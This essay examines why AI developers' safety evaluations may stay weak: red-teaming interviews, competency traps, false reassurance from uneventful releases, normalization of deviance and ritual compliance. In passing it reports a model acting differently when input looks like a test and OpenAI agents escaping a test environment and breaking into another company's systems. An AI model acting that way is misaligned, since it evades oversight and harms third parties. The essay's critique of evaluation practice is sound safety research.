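The example assumes that people inside a company have little reason to challenge a test. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) provides some evidence about this from interviews with 17 people in China who worked in or near red teaming of generative AI. The group included company employees, contractors, a product manager and university researchers. Ren and colleagues recruited the first participants through sites such as LinkedIn and WeChat, asked them to suggest others, and then looked for themes in the interview transcripts.

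One theme in the study is organizational resistance. Eleven participants described red teaming that began only after developers had built the software, and four said it happened just before release. By then, a serious finding means expensive changes and perhaps a delay. One tester recalled a manager hinting, on the fifth day of an exercise, that the testers should let the defenders (the blue team) win to avoid trouble later.

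Another tester worked on a weather prediction system. The red team got into it and paused the sensors that supplied it. The team also produced fake disaster reports. Managers at first thought they could use these to promote the product on social media, but later they angrily ordered the testers to stop. The problem lay in the system's basic design, and the defenders could not fix it. This looks much like the truce Nelson and Winter described. The testers could look for faults, but they met strong opposition when they found one that threatened the product's design. They were also often in a weak position to argue. One government project had six junior red teamers and 17 senior engineers on the blue team.

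A second theme is organizational inertia, in which a red team finds few problems because of how the team works, not because the system is safe. One participant explained that testers who work closely with developers know how the model was trained, so they tend to look for faults in the training process and run into the developers' defences. Another recalled a manager telling testers not to reuse attacks already published online, because the engineers would have fixed those. If the testers followed that instruction, they could not check whether the engineers had done so.

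Ren and colleagues' third theme, which they call organizational mediocracy, is doing just enough to satisfy regulators. One expert tested a government chatbot against a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms. An engineer at an online shopping company said the company did not want to be the least compliant in AI safety but would "aim to be the second least".

The study shows how pressure from colleagues and managers can weaken a test, but it provides much less evidence about how long a weak test stays in use. More than half of the participants had been red teaming for under a year, so few could have watched one test stay in use through many releases. Five were university researchers. The interviewers also spoke mainly to testers, and managers might have explained the same events differently.

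The findings may also apply less well to companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic because many of the participants tested products such as shopping, education or therapy apps, and the lists of banned terms reflect Chinese regulation. OpenAI and Anthropic also begin testing earlier and probably use more automation, since 11 of the participants in China had high hopes for automated red-teaming tools but did not rely on the ones available. The finding about resistance is the most likely to apply elsewhere, because a fault that requires a redesign is expensive for any company about to launch a product.

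### Are AI developers too young to have routines?

It may seem odd to apply a theory about settled organizations to OpenAI and Anthropic, which were founded in 2015 and 2021 and have changed greatly since. Nelson and Winter thought their account applied most naturally to organizations that provide the same product or service for long periods, such as toolmakers and schools, and wrote that research laboratories "do not fit neatly" into it. Levitt and March add that organizations can lose their routines when many of their members are new.

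A company's age matters less than how often its staff repeat a task. The pairs in the card game developed lasting habits after 15 hands. Anthropic's run of releases in the autumn of 2026 gave its staff plenty of repetition. A developer can build models inventively and still test them by routine. High turnover may even make the problem worse when a test is automated, because the software keeps running after the people who understood it have left.

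The objection is stronger when it concerns change. *Organizational Routines as a Source of Continuous Change* (Feldman, 2000) reports five things that Connie Gersick and Richard Hackman said in 1990 can lead a group to change its habitual routines: a new situation, a failure, a milestone in the group's work, an intervention that draws attention to its norms, and a change in its structure. AI developers experience most of these often. Anthropic, for instance, extended its alignment tests after its cybersecurity incidents.

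Feldman's own research suggests that routines can change even without such events. Over four years, she spent about 1,750 hours studying five annual routines in a university's student housing department, including hiring, budgeting and moving students in. She wanted to know why routines stay the same, so she chose the ones that seemed least likely to change, but most of them were changing substantially. When she began, job applicants interested in several residence halls had to apply to each one and could receive several offers. By the end, they submitted one application and received at most one offer.

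Feldman's explanation was that staff made changes when the results of their work fell short of what they wanted or revealed a new opportunity. Nelson and Winter later accepted much of this view. In *Applying organizational routines in understanding organizational change* (2005), written with Markus Becker and Nathalie Lazaric, they agreed that routines often take effort to carry out and are closely connected with important sources of change.

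If Feldman is right, staff will fix a routine only after they see that it has produced a poor result. METR's staff could see this in the wide margins of error on their time-horizon test. When an evaluation passes safe and dangerous models alike, staff see no such sign of a problem. They may keep improving what they can see, such as how fast the evaluation runs or how clearly it presents the scores, without making it any better at detecting danger.

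## Competency traps

People get better at whatever they do often, so a familiar test can give better results than a superior one that staff have hardly tried. In what Levitt and March called a competency trap, good results with an inferior procedure lead an organization to keep practising it, so its staff never get enough experience with the superior one to make it worth using.

The trap depends on the well-established finding that practice makes work more efficient. Research on aircraft production in the 1930s and 1940s found that the labour cost of an airframe fell as a factory built more of them. If the first airframe costs *C*, the *n*th costs about *C* × *n*^(−*a*), where *a* reflects how quickly the cost falls. If *a* is 0.32, for example, the cost of the latest airframe falls by about a fifth each time the total number built doubles. Researchers later found similar curves for many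 products, although the rate of improvement varied widely.

When an organization compares two procedures by their results, those results reflect both how good each procedure could be and how much practice staff have had with it. Someone who has used one program for years will finish a job faster with it than with a better program they are using for the first time. If people choose by results, they go back to the old program and get still more practice with it.

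Levitt and March thought the trap does the most harm when newer procedures are better than older ones. This is common in a developing technology, where each improvement arrives after organizations have built up skill in the previous method. An organization is more likely to get stuck if it settles quickly on whichever procedure looks best, and less likely if its staff master new procedures quickly or if the new procedure is so much better that the old one is hard to defend.

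### An example with two safety tests

To illustrate the trap with invented numbers, suppose an AI developer can assess the risk of biological misuse with either a question set or a trial in which people attempt tasks with and without the model. The staff know the question set well, and it yields 6 units of useful evidence per release. The trial yields only 3 units at first because the team picks unsuitable tasks and loses participants, but its yield rises by one unit with each repetition, up to 10.

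| Release | Question set, this release | Question set, total | Trial, this release | Trial, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 6 | 12 | 4 | 7 |
| 3 | 6 | 18 | 5 | 12 |
| 4 | 6 | 24 | 6 | 18 |
| 5 | 6 | 30 | 7 | 25 |
| 6 | 6 | 36 | 8 | 33 |
| 7 | 6 | 42 | 9 | 42 |
| 8 | 6 | 48 | 10 | 52 |
| 12 | 6 | 72 | 10 | 92 |

A team that always picks whatever did best last time would run the trial once, get 3 units and never use it again. Even a more patient team might give up, because the trial does not beat the question set until its fifth use.

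Keeping the question set is sensible for a team that will assess fewer than seven releases, since the trial would not have time to catch up. The totals are equal after seven releases, and the trial leads from the eighth. By keeping the question set, a team that assesses 12 releases loses 20 units, and one that assesses 20 loses 52. An outsider who saw only that all three teams kept the question set could not tell that the first had used good judgment and the other two were in a trap.

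Changing the numbers shows why Levitt and March's conditions matter. If the trial improved by three units each time, it would catch up after three releases. If it yielded 7 units on its first use, even the team that looks only at the latest result would switch at once. If saturation lowered the old question set's yield by one unit per release, the set would yield only 2 units by the fifth release, and a team that remembered getting 3 from the trial would go back to the trial.

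At Anthropic's pace in the autumn of 2026, an AI developer's eighth release would come only about eight months after its first. But the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues took eight weeks, so a team would need more than a year to run eight such trials in a row. Models might change so much in that time that some of the team's early experience no longer applied.

The example also assumes that the team must choose one test. A developer that can pay for both would still get the question set's 6 units at every release while its staff learned to run the trial.

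### Why planning ahead does not remove the bias

Even a team that plans ahead can fall into this trap. In *Revisiting the competency trap*, Denrell and Le Mens (2020) consider a rational learner who plans ahead and optimally balances trying alternatives against using the one that looks best. This learner still comes to prefer options that start well and get worse with practice over options that start badly and improve, when both have the same expected value.

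People correct some mistakes more readily than others. A team that overrates a test keeps using it and finds out, but a team that underrates a test stops using it and never learns of the mistake. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and then avoided cold ones too. They offered it as an explanation for resistance to change that doesn't assume people are timid or conservative by nature.

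Suppose many teams have an old test worth 6 units, and each tries a new test that yields either 4 or 10 on each use with equal probability, so it is worth 7 on average. Half of the teams get 10, keep using the new test and gradually learn that it is worth 7. The other half get 4, drop it and continue to believe it is worth 4. The teams' average estimate of the new test is then 5.5, which is below the old test's 6 even though the new test is better.

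This can happen even if a team does not abandon a test completely. According to Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, the bias also appears when people use an option less often because they think it is inferior, since they then have less evidence to correct their opinion.

Tests that improve with practice are at the greatest disadvantage because their first results understate what they can do. Denrell and Le Mens conclude that many selection methods, even optimally designed ones, will be biased against such "late-bloomers". Patience and planning may still reduce the losses. A team can also avoid the problem by studying other people's results to learn about a test without using it.

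### The myopia of learning

Levinthal and March (1993), in *The Myopia of Learning*, treat the competency trap as one result of a more general problem, which is that learning from experience favours what is close at hand. Organizations that learn this way tend to neglect the long run, the wider system they belong to, and failures.

Levinthal and March use Ford as an example of neglecting the long run. The company became so efficient at making the Model T that it had to close its factory for a long time to switch to the Model A. Improving a current method brings quick and fairly certain rewards, whereas experiments tend to do worse at first. March (1991) writes in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* that feedback on existing methods is also faster and clearer. Levinthal and March add that managers who change jobs often have little reason to wait for distant rewards. In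 the example above, a manager who adopted the trial and changed jobs after four releases would leave the team 6 units behind, and a successor would get the credit for the recovery.

Levinthal and March argue that refining an existing technology reduces the pressure to look for a better one. For example, an engineer who halves the running time of a weak question set does something useful, but also removes one of the complaints that might have led the team to replace it.

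The wider system suffers because an organization that experiments spends its own time and money, while others share the benefit. If a developer spends a year learning to run good human trials and publishes its method, its competitors can copy it. Each company may therefore prefer to wait for the others, and if they all wait, nobody develops the method.

Organizations learn too little from failures because failures become rarer with experience, and the worst ones hardly ever happen. Levinthal and March expected most people in nuclear safety to become overconfident for this reason. An evaluation team that has never seen one of its approved models cause a catastrophe is in a similar position.

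March also simulated how organizations stop learning. In the simulation, 50 people gradually adopted their organization's shared beliefs, while the organization updated those beliefs by copying the members whose own beliefs were more accurate. The organization's beliefs ended up more accurate when people adopted them slowly, because it could learn only from members who still disagreed with it. If real companies work this way, a developer that quickly trains new evaluators in its usual methods may lose some of its best chances to find flaws in those methods.

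Constantly changing routines can also trap an organization. In the opposite "failure trap", which Levinthal and March describe, an organization tries a new idea, gets poor results, replaces it and fails again. Most new ideas are bad, and even good ones perform poorly until people have practised them. An AI developer that replaced its tests at every release would never learn to run any of them well. Levinthal and March thought an organization could escape the competency trap if its targets rose quickly enough to make current results look inadequate, or if it received exaggerated reports of the benefits of experimenting.

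### Evidence from AI developers

The best-documented reason for keeping an old test is to compare new models with earlier ones. *Silent Updates* (2026) found that six of nine AI providers publish safety comparisons between successive versions. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.7 with the cybersecurity tests it had used for Claude Mythos Preview so that the results would be comparable. It acknowledged that the latest models had saturated nearly all of its "capture the flag" tests, in which a model breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. Opus 4.7 succeeded in 96% of its attempts at one set of these tests.

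A developer can change tests and still compare models by running the new test on old models too. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic introduced a new set of extended conversations about elections and reported results for both Opus 5 and the earlier Opus 4.8. This is easy when software runs the test, but a human trial would need more participants to test the old model, which makes changing methods harder.

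Developers also reuse test software. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 lists six named AI research tasks, and five of them appear again in the Index's account of Opus 4.7, two versions later. Anthropic did not use these tasks to decide whether Opus 4.7 had crossed its threshold for AI research. It relied on how fast its models' capabilities were improving and on the judgment of its Responsible Scaling Officer. Google ran five of the seven tasks in a 2024 benchmark using METR's existing software with few changes.

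Anthropic's reasons for reusing the tasks are undocumented. It may have kept them because they were already built, or because staff found them informative as background. Either way, this is not a clear competency trap, because Anthropic based its decision on other evidence.

The role of staff skills is also an inference, because developers publish little about how their evaluators improve. But there is good evidence that human trials require skills people learn by running them. Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, put volunteers through a laboratory procedure to see where problems would arise. Volunteers without AI could mostly complete it, which left little room to show whether AI helped. The researchers also had trouble with the software volunteers used for video and voice. They concluded that such studies should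 describe how AI changes people's behaviour instead of trying to prove statistically that it helps.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting evaluations, lists other difficulties. Search engines now include AI, so people in the comparison group may use it without meaning to, and some may use a chatbot at home. The incentives researchers offer can greatly affect how well participants perform. A team running its first trial could easily make several of these mistakes and learn little about the model, like the team that got 3 units in the example.

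Human trials seem to have fallen out of use for some leading models. In its July 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute found no report of a controlled trial measuring how much any of the nine companies' flagship models helps people cause harm. The one exception was a Google study that tested manipulation with human participants. Anthropic had run two such controlled trials with Opus 4.6, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had coordinated and helped to fund a laboratory trial that included an earlier Google model. The institute found no mention of a randomized trial from OpenAI since the GPT-5 system card.

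A competency trap would produce this pattern, but so would other causes. Anthropic judged Opus 4.7 to be less capable than Mythos Preview, so it may have expected to learn little from another trial. Some companies may have run trials without reporting them. A trial also costs far more than a question set.

Amazon is a strong counterexample. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty et al., 2026) describes a trial covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Amazon and its partners invited more than 7,000 people, and 527 with limited scientific training took part. One group planned a simulated attack with an unreleased model, another used only an ordinary search engine, and a third started without the model and then used it to revise their plans. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones the model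 had influenced.

Experts rated the model's instructions as expert-level in 19% of cases for biological weapons, 26% for nuclear, 68% for radiological and 69% for chemical. But the model materially improved people's plans only for radiological weapons. It would have failed a test of instruction quality alone in all four fields, because the researchers had set that limit at 10%. After Amazon added training and filters to address the radiological risk, a second round of testing found that the model no longer exceeded the limits the researchers had set in advance.

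Amazon was evidently willing to run a human trial even though other methods were easier. Several of the researchers worked for an outside firm, Nemesys Insights, so Amazon did not have to develop all the necessary skill internally. Its next trial should be easier because the team can reuse the recruitment rules and grading system, although Gupta and colleagues warn that relying on human experts is expensive and hard to scale. They suggest that AI could do a first round of grading for people to check.

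### When nobody knows whether a test works

The worked example assumes that a team can see how much evidence each test yields, but teams running safety evaluations rarely can. Staff can more easily see whether a test ran on time and whether the results were ready for the system card. Levitt and March observed that organizations judge success against targets, and that different groups often have different targets. If a team's target is to deliver a score before launch, "favorable performance" may mean only that the test finished on schedule.

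It makes sense to use the term "competency trap" only when practice could change which test scores higher on the team's own measure. In the example, the team measures evidence, and the trial would score higher if the team gave it enough time. Lack of practice is the only obstacle. But suppose the team judges tests by how long they take. The question set takes a day, while the trial takes 56 days at first and perhaps 40 once the team is skilled, so no amount of practice will make the trial faster than the question set. That team's problem is that it has chosen the wrong measure of success.

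The two teams also need different remedies. A developer could get the first team out of the trap by paying for several rounds of practice with the other test. The second team would complete those rounds and then return to the question set, because the question set would still be faster. That team first needs to compare how well the two tests detect deliberately planted flaws.

A lack of feedback also worsens the bias that Denrell and Le Mens describe. In their account, people who overrate an option discover the mistake by using it. But staff may use a safety test for years without finding out that it misses dangerous models, so they can keep overrating the old test as well as underrating the new one.

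Saturation is easy to notice because it shows in the scores, and developers have responded to it. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google created a second, harder set of cybersecurity challenges, and OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on simulated networks and well-defended software as well as on hacking puzzles that the model had saturated. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic also describes new and harder tests of its safeguards. A test of the wrong ability is much harder to notice, because its scores can stay in the middle of the range for years. If this feedback determines which tests developers replace, they will probably replace saturated tests fairly quickly and keep tests of the wrong ability for much longer.

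## False lessons from releases without visible harm

When staff cannot tell from a test's scores whether it works, they may look instead at what happened after release. If their company tested its last 20 models and none of them caused a disaster, they may conclude that the tests work. Levitt and March called this kind of mistake superstitious learning. People feel strongly that they have learned something, but "the connections between actions and outcomes are misspecified".

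*Superstitious Learning Revisited* (Zollo, 2005) traces the idea to the psychologist B. F. Skinner's 1948 experiments with pigeons. Skinner dropped food into a cage at regular intervals, whatever the birds did. The birds began to repeat what they happened to be doing when the food first appeared, such as walking in circles.

Organizations learn false lessons when their success hardly depends on what they do. In very good times, or when targets are low, only an exceptionally bad routine leads to failure. The organization credits whichever routine it was using and stops trying others, so early and fairly arbitrary choices determine which routine survives. If catastrophes are rare, a safety team whose target is to avoid one will nearly always succeed, whether or not its tests are any good.

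### What 20 quiet releases can show

Suppose again that 10% of models are dangerous, and that a dangerous model has a one in ten chance of causing a visible disaster if released. The company releases only models that pass its test.

| Test | Chance that a released model is dangerous | Chance of 20 releases without a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 10% | 82% |
| Flags 30% of dangerous models | 7.6% | 86% |
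| Flags 90% of dangerous models | 1.2% | 98% |

A company with no safety test would probably also see no visible harm from its releases. Twenty releases without visible harm are only about 1.2 times as likely with the best test as with none, so they should hardly change anyone's opinion of the test.

One manager might conclude from a record without visible harm that a test works, and another that the company could drop it. *Interpreting Near Misses*, published by AIHA, an American association for workplace health specialists, points out that people who have never had a serious accident tend to think precautions are unnecessary, like snapping their fingers to keep elephants away when there are no elephants.

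Uneventful releases put only a weak upper limit on how dangerous releases are. If every release has the same independent chance *p* of causing serious harm, the chance that 20 releases cause none is (1 − *p*)^20, which stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 14%. So at 95% confidence, 20 uneventful releases are compatible with a risk of up to about 14% per release. The true risk may be far lower, but to show with the same confidence that it is below 1%, a company would need 299 uneventful releases, which would take nearly 29 years at one release every five weeks.

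Even the 14% limit assumes that the releases are alike, which is wrong if each model is more capable than the last. As an extreme example, suppose the first release has a 1 in 10 million chance of causing serious harm and the risk doubles with each release. The company would still have about a 90% chance of getting through 20 releases without harm, but the risk from the 21st would be about 10%.

In their 1991 article *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer*, March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz suggested that organizations with so few events to learn from could examine each one in more detail and from more points of view, and could also study what nearly happened. For example, an airline that has had no crashes can investigate near-collisions. But they warned that a near-collision is ambiguous, because it shows both that the danger was real and that the crew avoided it.

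Levitt and March saw a similar trade-off in "hypothetical histories", or accounts of events that might have occurred. People can discuss these more openly than a real disaster, after which they may argue about who was responsible and who should pay. But nobody can check what would have happened.

### Experiments on near misses

People often treat a near miss as reassuring. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, define a near miss as an event in which chance helped avert failure. They asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and significantly lower after a failure.

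The manager had made the same decisions each time, so participants were partly rating luck. Participants also thought the manager deserved a promotion more after a near miss than after a failure, according to Dillon and Tinsley's summary in *Management Insights* (2008). An organization that promotes people on this basis will reward some for risks that happened to turn out well.

Later experiments tested whether near misses affect what people do next. In one, Dillon and Tinsley showed everyone the same failure data but gave only one group an extra paragraph describing near misses. People who knew about near misses were more likely to choose a risky option because the situation felt safer to them.

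Dillon and Tinsley's analysis suggested that people felt less at risk after a near miss without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. The researchers had also considered whether people felt safer because they took survival as evidence that the danger was small, which can be reasonable. If the analysis is right, asking staff to calculate a probability may not be enough to correct the bias, because they can state the right number and still act on how safe they feel.

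People's response to a near miss also depends on how they interpret it. *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (Schneier, 2015) quotes later work by Tinsley and Dillon with Matthew Cronin. The three researchers found that people underestimated later dangers when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur (a "resilient" near miss). People don't relax their precautions in the same way when they see it as a disaster that almost happened (a "vulnerable" near miss). A company could therefore reduce the problem by investigating how close it came to harm and telling its staff what it finds.

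The experiments may understate the difficulty for AI developers, because the participants could at least see the near miss. If a model gives useful weapons advice to someone who then loses interest, the developer may never find out and would count the release as a success.

Success can also stop an organization from looking for better methods. In a study of airlines described by Georgetown University, Peter Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley argue that apparent success "tends to breed complacency", so managers make their existing routines permanent and put less effort into finding improvements.

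### Overconfidence in bank mergers

Zollo found signs of superstitious learning outside the laboratory, in a study of 167 acquisitions that 29 American banks made between 1986 and 1995. Managers rated their banks' past acquisitions on a five-point scale from "many problems" to "great". Zollo compared these ratings with how the bank's shares performed against those of companies of similar size and valuation over the three years after each purchase.

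The ratings and the returns were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.063. Banks that rated more of their earlier acquisitions as successes tended to get worse returns from the next one. Some of this could be regression to the mean, the tendency for an unusually good result to precede a more ordinary one, so Zollo checked whether the pattern was stronger at banks that had made more acquisitions. It was. The most natural explanation is that experience had increased managers' confidence faster than their competence, which Zollo calls a "confidence trap".

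In Levitt and March's account, people know the outcome but misunderstand its cause. Zollo's bankers may also have misjudged whether an acquisition had succeeded. AI evaluators could make both mistakes. They may wrongly credit a test for a harmless release, or believe a release was harmless because nobody has reported the harm it caused.

The problem disappeared at banks with many written tools for managing acquisitions, such as checklists, manuals and financial models. Zollo argued that writing these tools forces managers to explain why a step works. A safety team could get the same benefit by writing down what evidence connects a test score to danger. But Zollo counted the tools and did not observe how managers wrote them. A team can easily write a good manual for running a test without asking whether the test detects anything.

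The study was small, and a bank's share price depends on much more than one acquisition. These limitations could explain why ratings and returns barely matched, but they don't easily explain why confident, experienced banks did worse. AI evaluators may find it even harder to correct their confidence, because they have no measure of results equivalent to three years of share prices.

### *Challenger* and the normalization of deviance

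Organizations can also get used to a warning that everyone can see. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, her 1996 book about the loss of NASA's space shuttle *Challenger*. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals called O-rings had hardened in the cold and let hot gas escape from a joint in one of the booster rockets.

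NASA had known about flaws in the joint for years. Human Factors 101's *Space Shuttle Challenger* reports that engineers identified them as early as 1978, and that O-rings had failed on previous flights. But the failures followed no predictable pattern and affected few joints at a time, so engineers decided the basic design was sound. They classed the risk as acceptable and looked for a fix that did not require a radical redesign.

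Each safe return made the damage seem more normal. By January 1986 the shuttle had launched successfully 24 times. Even ignoring the evidence that the seals were failing, that record was compatible with losing up to about 12% of flights, by the same calculation as for the 20 releases.

On the evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued against flying in such cold weather, but by then the burden of proof had shifted to them. PMI's *Requirements for building technical teams*, by a former director of astrophysics at NASA, cites Vaughan's observation that delaying a launch took a much stronger technical argument than going ahead. The engineers could not prove that the seals would fail.

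Vaughan found "no intentional managerial wrongdoing, no rule violations, no conspiracy". Some actions that later looked like misconduct had an innocent explanation. A few weeks before the launch, for instance, staff had marked the O-ring problem as closed in a computer tracking system. Investigators saw this as misconduct, but two task forces were still working on the problem, and the engineers involved knew it.

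An AI developer could normalize a departure from its original standard in a similar way. Suppose a model sometimes behaves differently when its input looks like a test, and the safety team delays the release to investigate. The next model does the same, and the team releases it with a warning. After several uneventful releases, the system card covers the behaviour in a standard paragraph and nobody suggests a delay.

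A team could follow its policy exactly, see no warning signs and still fall into superstitious learning by wrongly crediting its tests for the absence of disasters. Deliberate rule-breaking is different because the person knows what the rule requires, as when a manager hides a bad test result to protect a launch date. Penalties might deter that manager, but they would do little about a team that sincerely believes it is following the rules.

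### Are AI developers drifting towards disaster?

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI developers face the conditions that led to the *Challenger* disaster, the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. If the paper is right, a developer could complete every safety process and still be heading for a catastrophe. The argument relies on four mechanisms: production pressure, false assurance from past success, structural secrecy and the erosion of independent oversight.

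Barkett and colleagues argue that commercial competition and rivalry between the United States and China create production pressure, and that people who want to be cautious now have to prove their case, as they did at NASA. There is good evidence of this pressure, including reports that some outside testers now get days with a new model instead of weeks.

It is less clear that the burden of proof has shifted. OpenAI has applied safeguards because it could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, which puts the burden on those who think the model is safe. Three of the four works that Barkett and colleagues cite for the shift date from 2018 or earlier, so they cannot show how today's developers make decisions. Production pressure also may not fully explain the decision to launch *Challenger*. Human Factors 101 notes that NASA had often delayed launches, sometimes for safety reasons.

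Barkett and colleagues describe a form of false assurance that is close to superstitious learning. They write that when a model passes its tests and causes no disaster, developers take this as confirmation that both the model and the tests are sound. In their account, each uneventful release then makes it harder to argue for stricter standards. Their evidence is mostly that benchmarks miss dangerous behaviour, which doesn't show what developers conclude from an uneventful release.

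When Anthropic placed Opus 5.5 below its threshold for novel weapons, it noted that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1. A long series of such comparisons could carry an early mistake forward. But Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk after its models misbehaved, and did not lower it when Opus 5.5 got a record score. Developers also can't call 2026 uneventful, because in July OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into another company's systems.

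Structural secrecy means that the division of labour and the chain of command keep information from the people who need it, even if nobody is hiding anything. As evidence, Barkett and colleagues cite the resignations of safety researchers who said their companies put products first, such as Jan Leike, OpenAI's former head of alignment. These resignations are better evidence of disagreement than of secrecy, because a head of alignment is senior enough to be heard, and leaders who overrule a warning do not lack information. The misleading account of a red-teaming exercise that Anthropic corrected in April is a better example of structural secrecy, but the correction took only three days.

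Barkett and colleagues are right that developers mostly define, run and enforce their own evaluations. They compare this to Boeing employees certifying safety on behalf of the US aviation regulator. But describing an "erosion" of oversight implies that it used to be stronger, and they themselves call AI governance "embryonic". Outside scrutiny has increased in places. METR's October investigation of Anthropic went much deeper than its short test of Opus 5.5, although Anthropic still decided what METR could publish.

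It is also hard to say what standard AI developers are deviating from. Barkett and colleagues argue that without a mature standard, practices that would otherwise look deviant "simply become the standard". This may be true, but it makes claims of deviance hard to test, because critics can call almost any practice deviant by comparing it with an unwritten standard. A developer's own safety framework is a better point of comparison. xAI clearly deviated from its framework when it released a model that exceeded a limit on lying the company had set a week earlier, but a week is too short for gradual drift.

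The choice of cases is a more serious weakness. Barkett and colleagues chose their three cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, which investigators do after disasters. Suppose that 80 organizations have all four mechanisms and four of them suffer a disaster. A researcher who studied only those four would find the mechanisms every time, even though the other 76 avoided disaster. Barkett and colleagues accept that their cases show how such processes work, "not how often they end in failure".

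Hindsight also affects the records themselves. Fifteen engineers took part in the final teleconference before the *Challenger* launch. Seven of them testified at the commission's televised hearings, and all seven had opposed launching. The commission might have reached different conclusions if it had also called engineers with other views.

Barkett and colleagues describe their contribution as "conceptual rather than empirical" and propose a way to test it. If developers are learning, changes to their safety frameworks should follow new safety information, and thresholds should become clearer or stricter. If they are normalizing deviance, changes should follow competitors' moves and become more permissive. The test is a good idea but hard to carry out, because in late 2026 new models and new safety findings both appeared every few weeks, so almost any revision would follow both. Researchers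 could make the test fairer by having people judge whether each revision was stricter or looser without knowing when the company made it. Until someone runs such a test, the argument is a good reason to look for normalization at AI developers, but not to assume it has happened.

### What safe use by millions of people can show

A developer might object that 20 is the wrong number to count, since people use a popular model millions of times. This objection is a good one for some harms. If 100 million conversations produced no case of a certain harm, and the company would have noticed any case, then at 95% confidence the harm occurs in fewer than about 3 in 100 million such conversations, which no test of a few thousand questions could show.

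The argument from a lack of visible harm works best for harms that could happen in ordinary use and that people notice quickly. For example, a model might insult its users, or delete their files when they ask it to tidy a folder. Many conversations give the model a chance to do these things, and people would soon complain. If no one complains, the company has good reason to think that the problem is rare.

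For biological weapons, most of those 100 million conversations are irrelevant. The relevant number is how many people seriously tried to build a weapon with the model's help. If 20 people tried and all of them failed, the chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 14%. An attempt might also take months, and the company might not know about it.

Large numbers of harmless conversations are also weak evidence about a model that would misbehave only if it had the chance to do serious damage. Ordinary conversations rarely offer that chance, so the model could behave well in all of them. Every copy would have the same flaw, so if a company gave a million copies control of important systems on the same day, they could all fail together.

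Gradual harms, such as changes in people's political opinions, are also hard to detect because a company that only watches its users cannot tell how their opinions would have changed without the model. It would need an experiment that compares them with similar people who did not use the model.

Developers could learn more from widespread use by looking for near misses. They could investigate how many people seriously tried to get help with a weapon, how far they got and what stopped them. If a filter blocked them, that is evidence that the filter works, but if the model helped them and they gave up for some other reason, the developer was lucky.

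## Evaluation as a display of diligence

An AI developer may also keep a weak test because people outside the company expect to see testing. Customers, journalists and regulators can seldom inspect a model themselves, so they look for signs that the company has been careful, such as a long system card. A test that detects nothing can still provide such a sign. Staff might keep the test even though they know it is weak, whereas in a competency trap or a case of superstitious learning they believe the test works.

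In ritualized compliance, an organization carries out a required safety activity for the sake of having done it, as happened with the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. The sociologist Robert Merton described a similar behavior in individuals. In 1938, he used the term "ritualism" for people who give up on a goal but keep following the rules for reaching it. In a 1940 essay on bureaucracy, he added that officials can become so attached to rules that following them becomes the goal. An evaluator who runs every test on a list, but no longer asks whether the list could reveal a dangerous model, is a ritualist in Merton's sense.

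In 1977 John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organizations adopt the offices, plans and procedures that their society considers rational, because these make them look legitimate and help them attract support. If the procedures get in the way of the work, the organization keeps them for show and carries on as before. This is called decoupling. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a school principal who introduces a formal plan to improve teaching but is seldom in the classroom to see whether teachers follow it. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) quotes Meyer and Rowan's remark that such ceremony "maintains appearances and validates an organization", and adds that employees may believe in it too if nobody keeps proper track of outcomes.

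Michael Power applied similar ideas to inspection in *The Audit Society* (1997), a book about the spread of auditing in Britain. An auditor often can't judge directly whether a hospital gives good care, so they check the hospital's own quality-control system. The hospital then puts effort into records that an auditor can check. The yearly outside review of Anthropic's procedures has the same weakness.

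In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) cite Power to warn that people can come to perform risk management for its own sake. They accuse the AI field of "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals", such as audits and documentation that focus on the model. Their evidence comes largely from disasters in other industries, so it is a reason to look for rituals at AI developers but cannot show how common they are.

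### Two kinds of decoupling

*From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) separates two gaps that earlier researchers had often treated as one. In policy-practice decoupling, an organization does not do what its policy says. In means-ends decoupling, it follows the policy, but doing so has little to do with the result the policy is supposed to bring. Bromley and Powell consider the means-ends gap more common and more consequential today. Outsiders increasingly demand transparency, and they are likely to see a broken promise as a moral failure. A company therefore has a reason to run a promised test even if the test is useless, since skipping it risks a scandal and running it produces results the company can show.

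Documented cases of an AI developer promising a particular test and never running it are hard to find, partly because outsiders depend on the company's own account. Google's update to Deep Think looked like such a case until Google said it had run further evaluations. A tester described a clearer gap between policy and practice to Ren and colleagues. After managers stopped the red team's attacks on a weather prediction system, the organization could still say that a red team had tested it.

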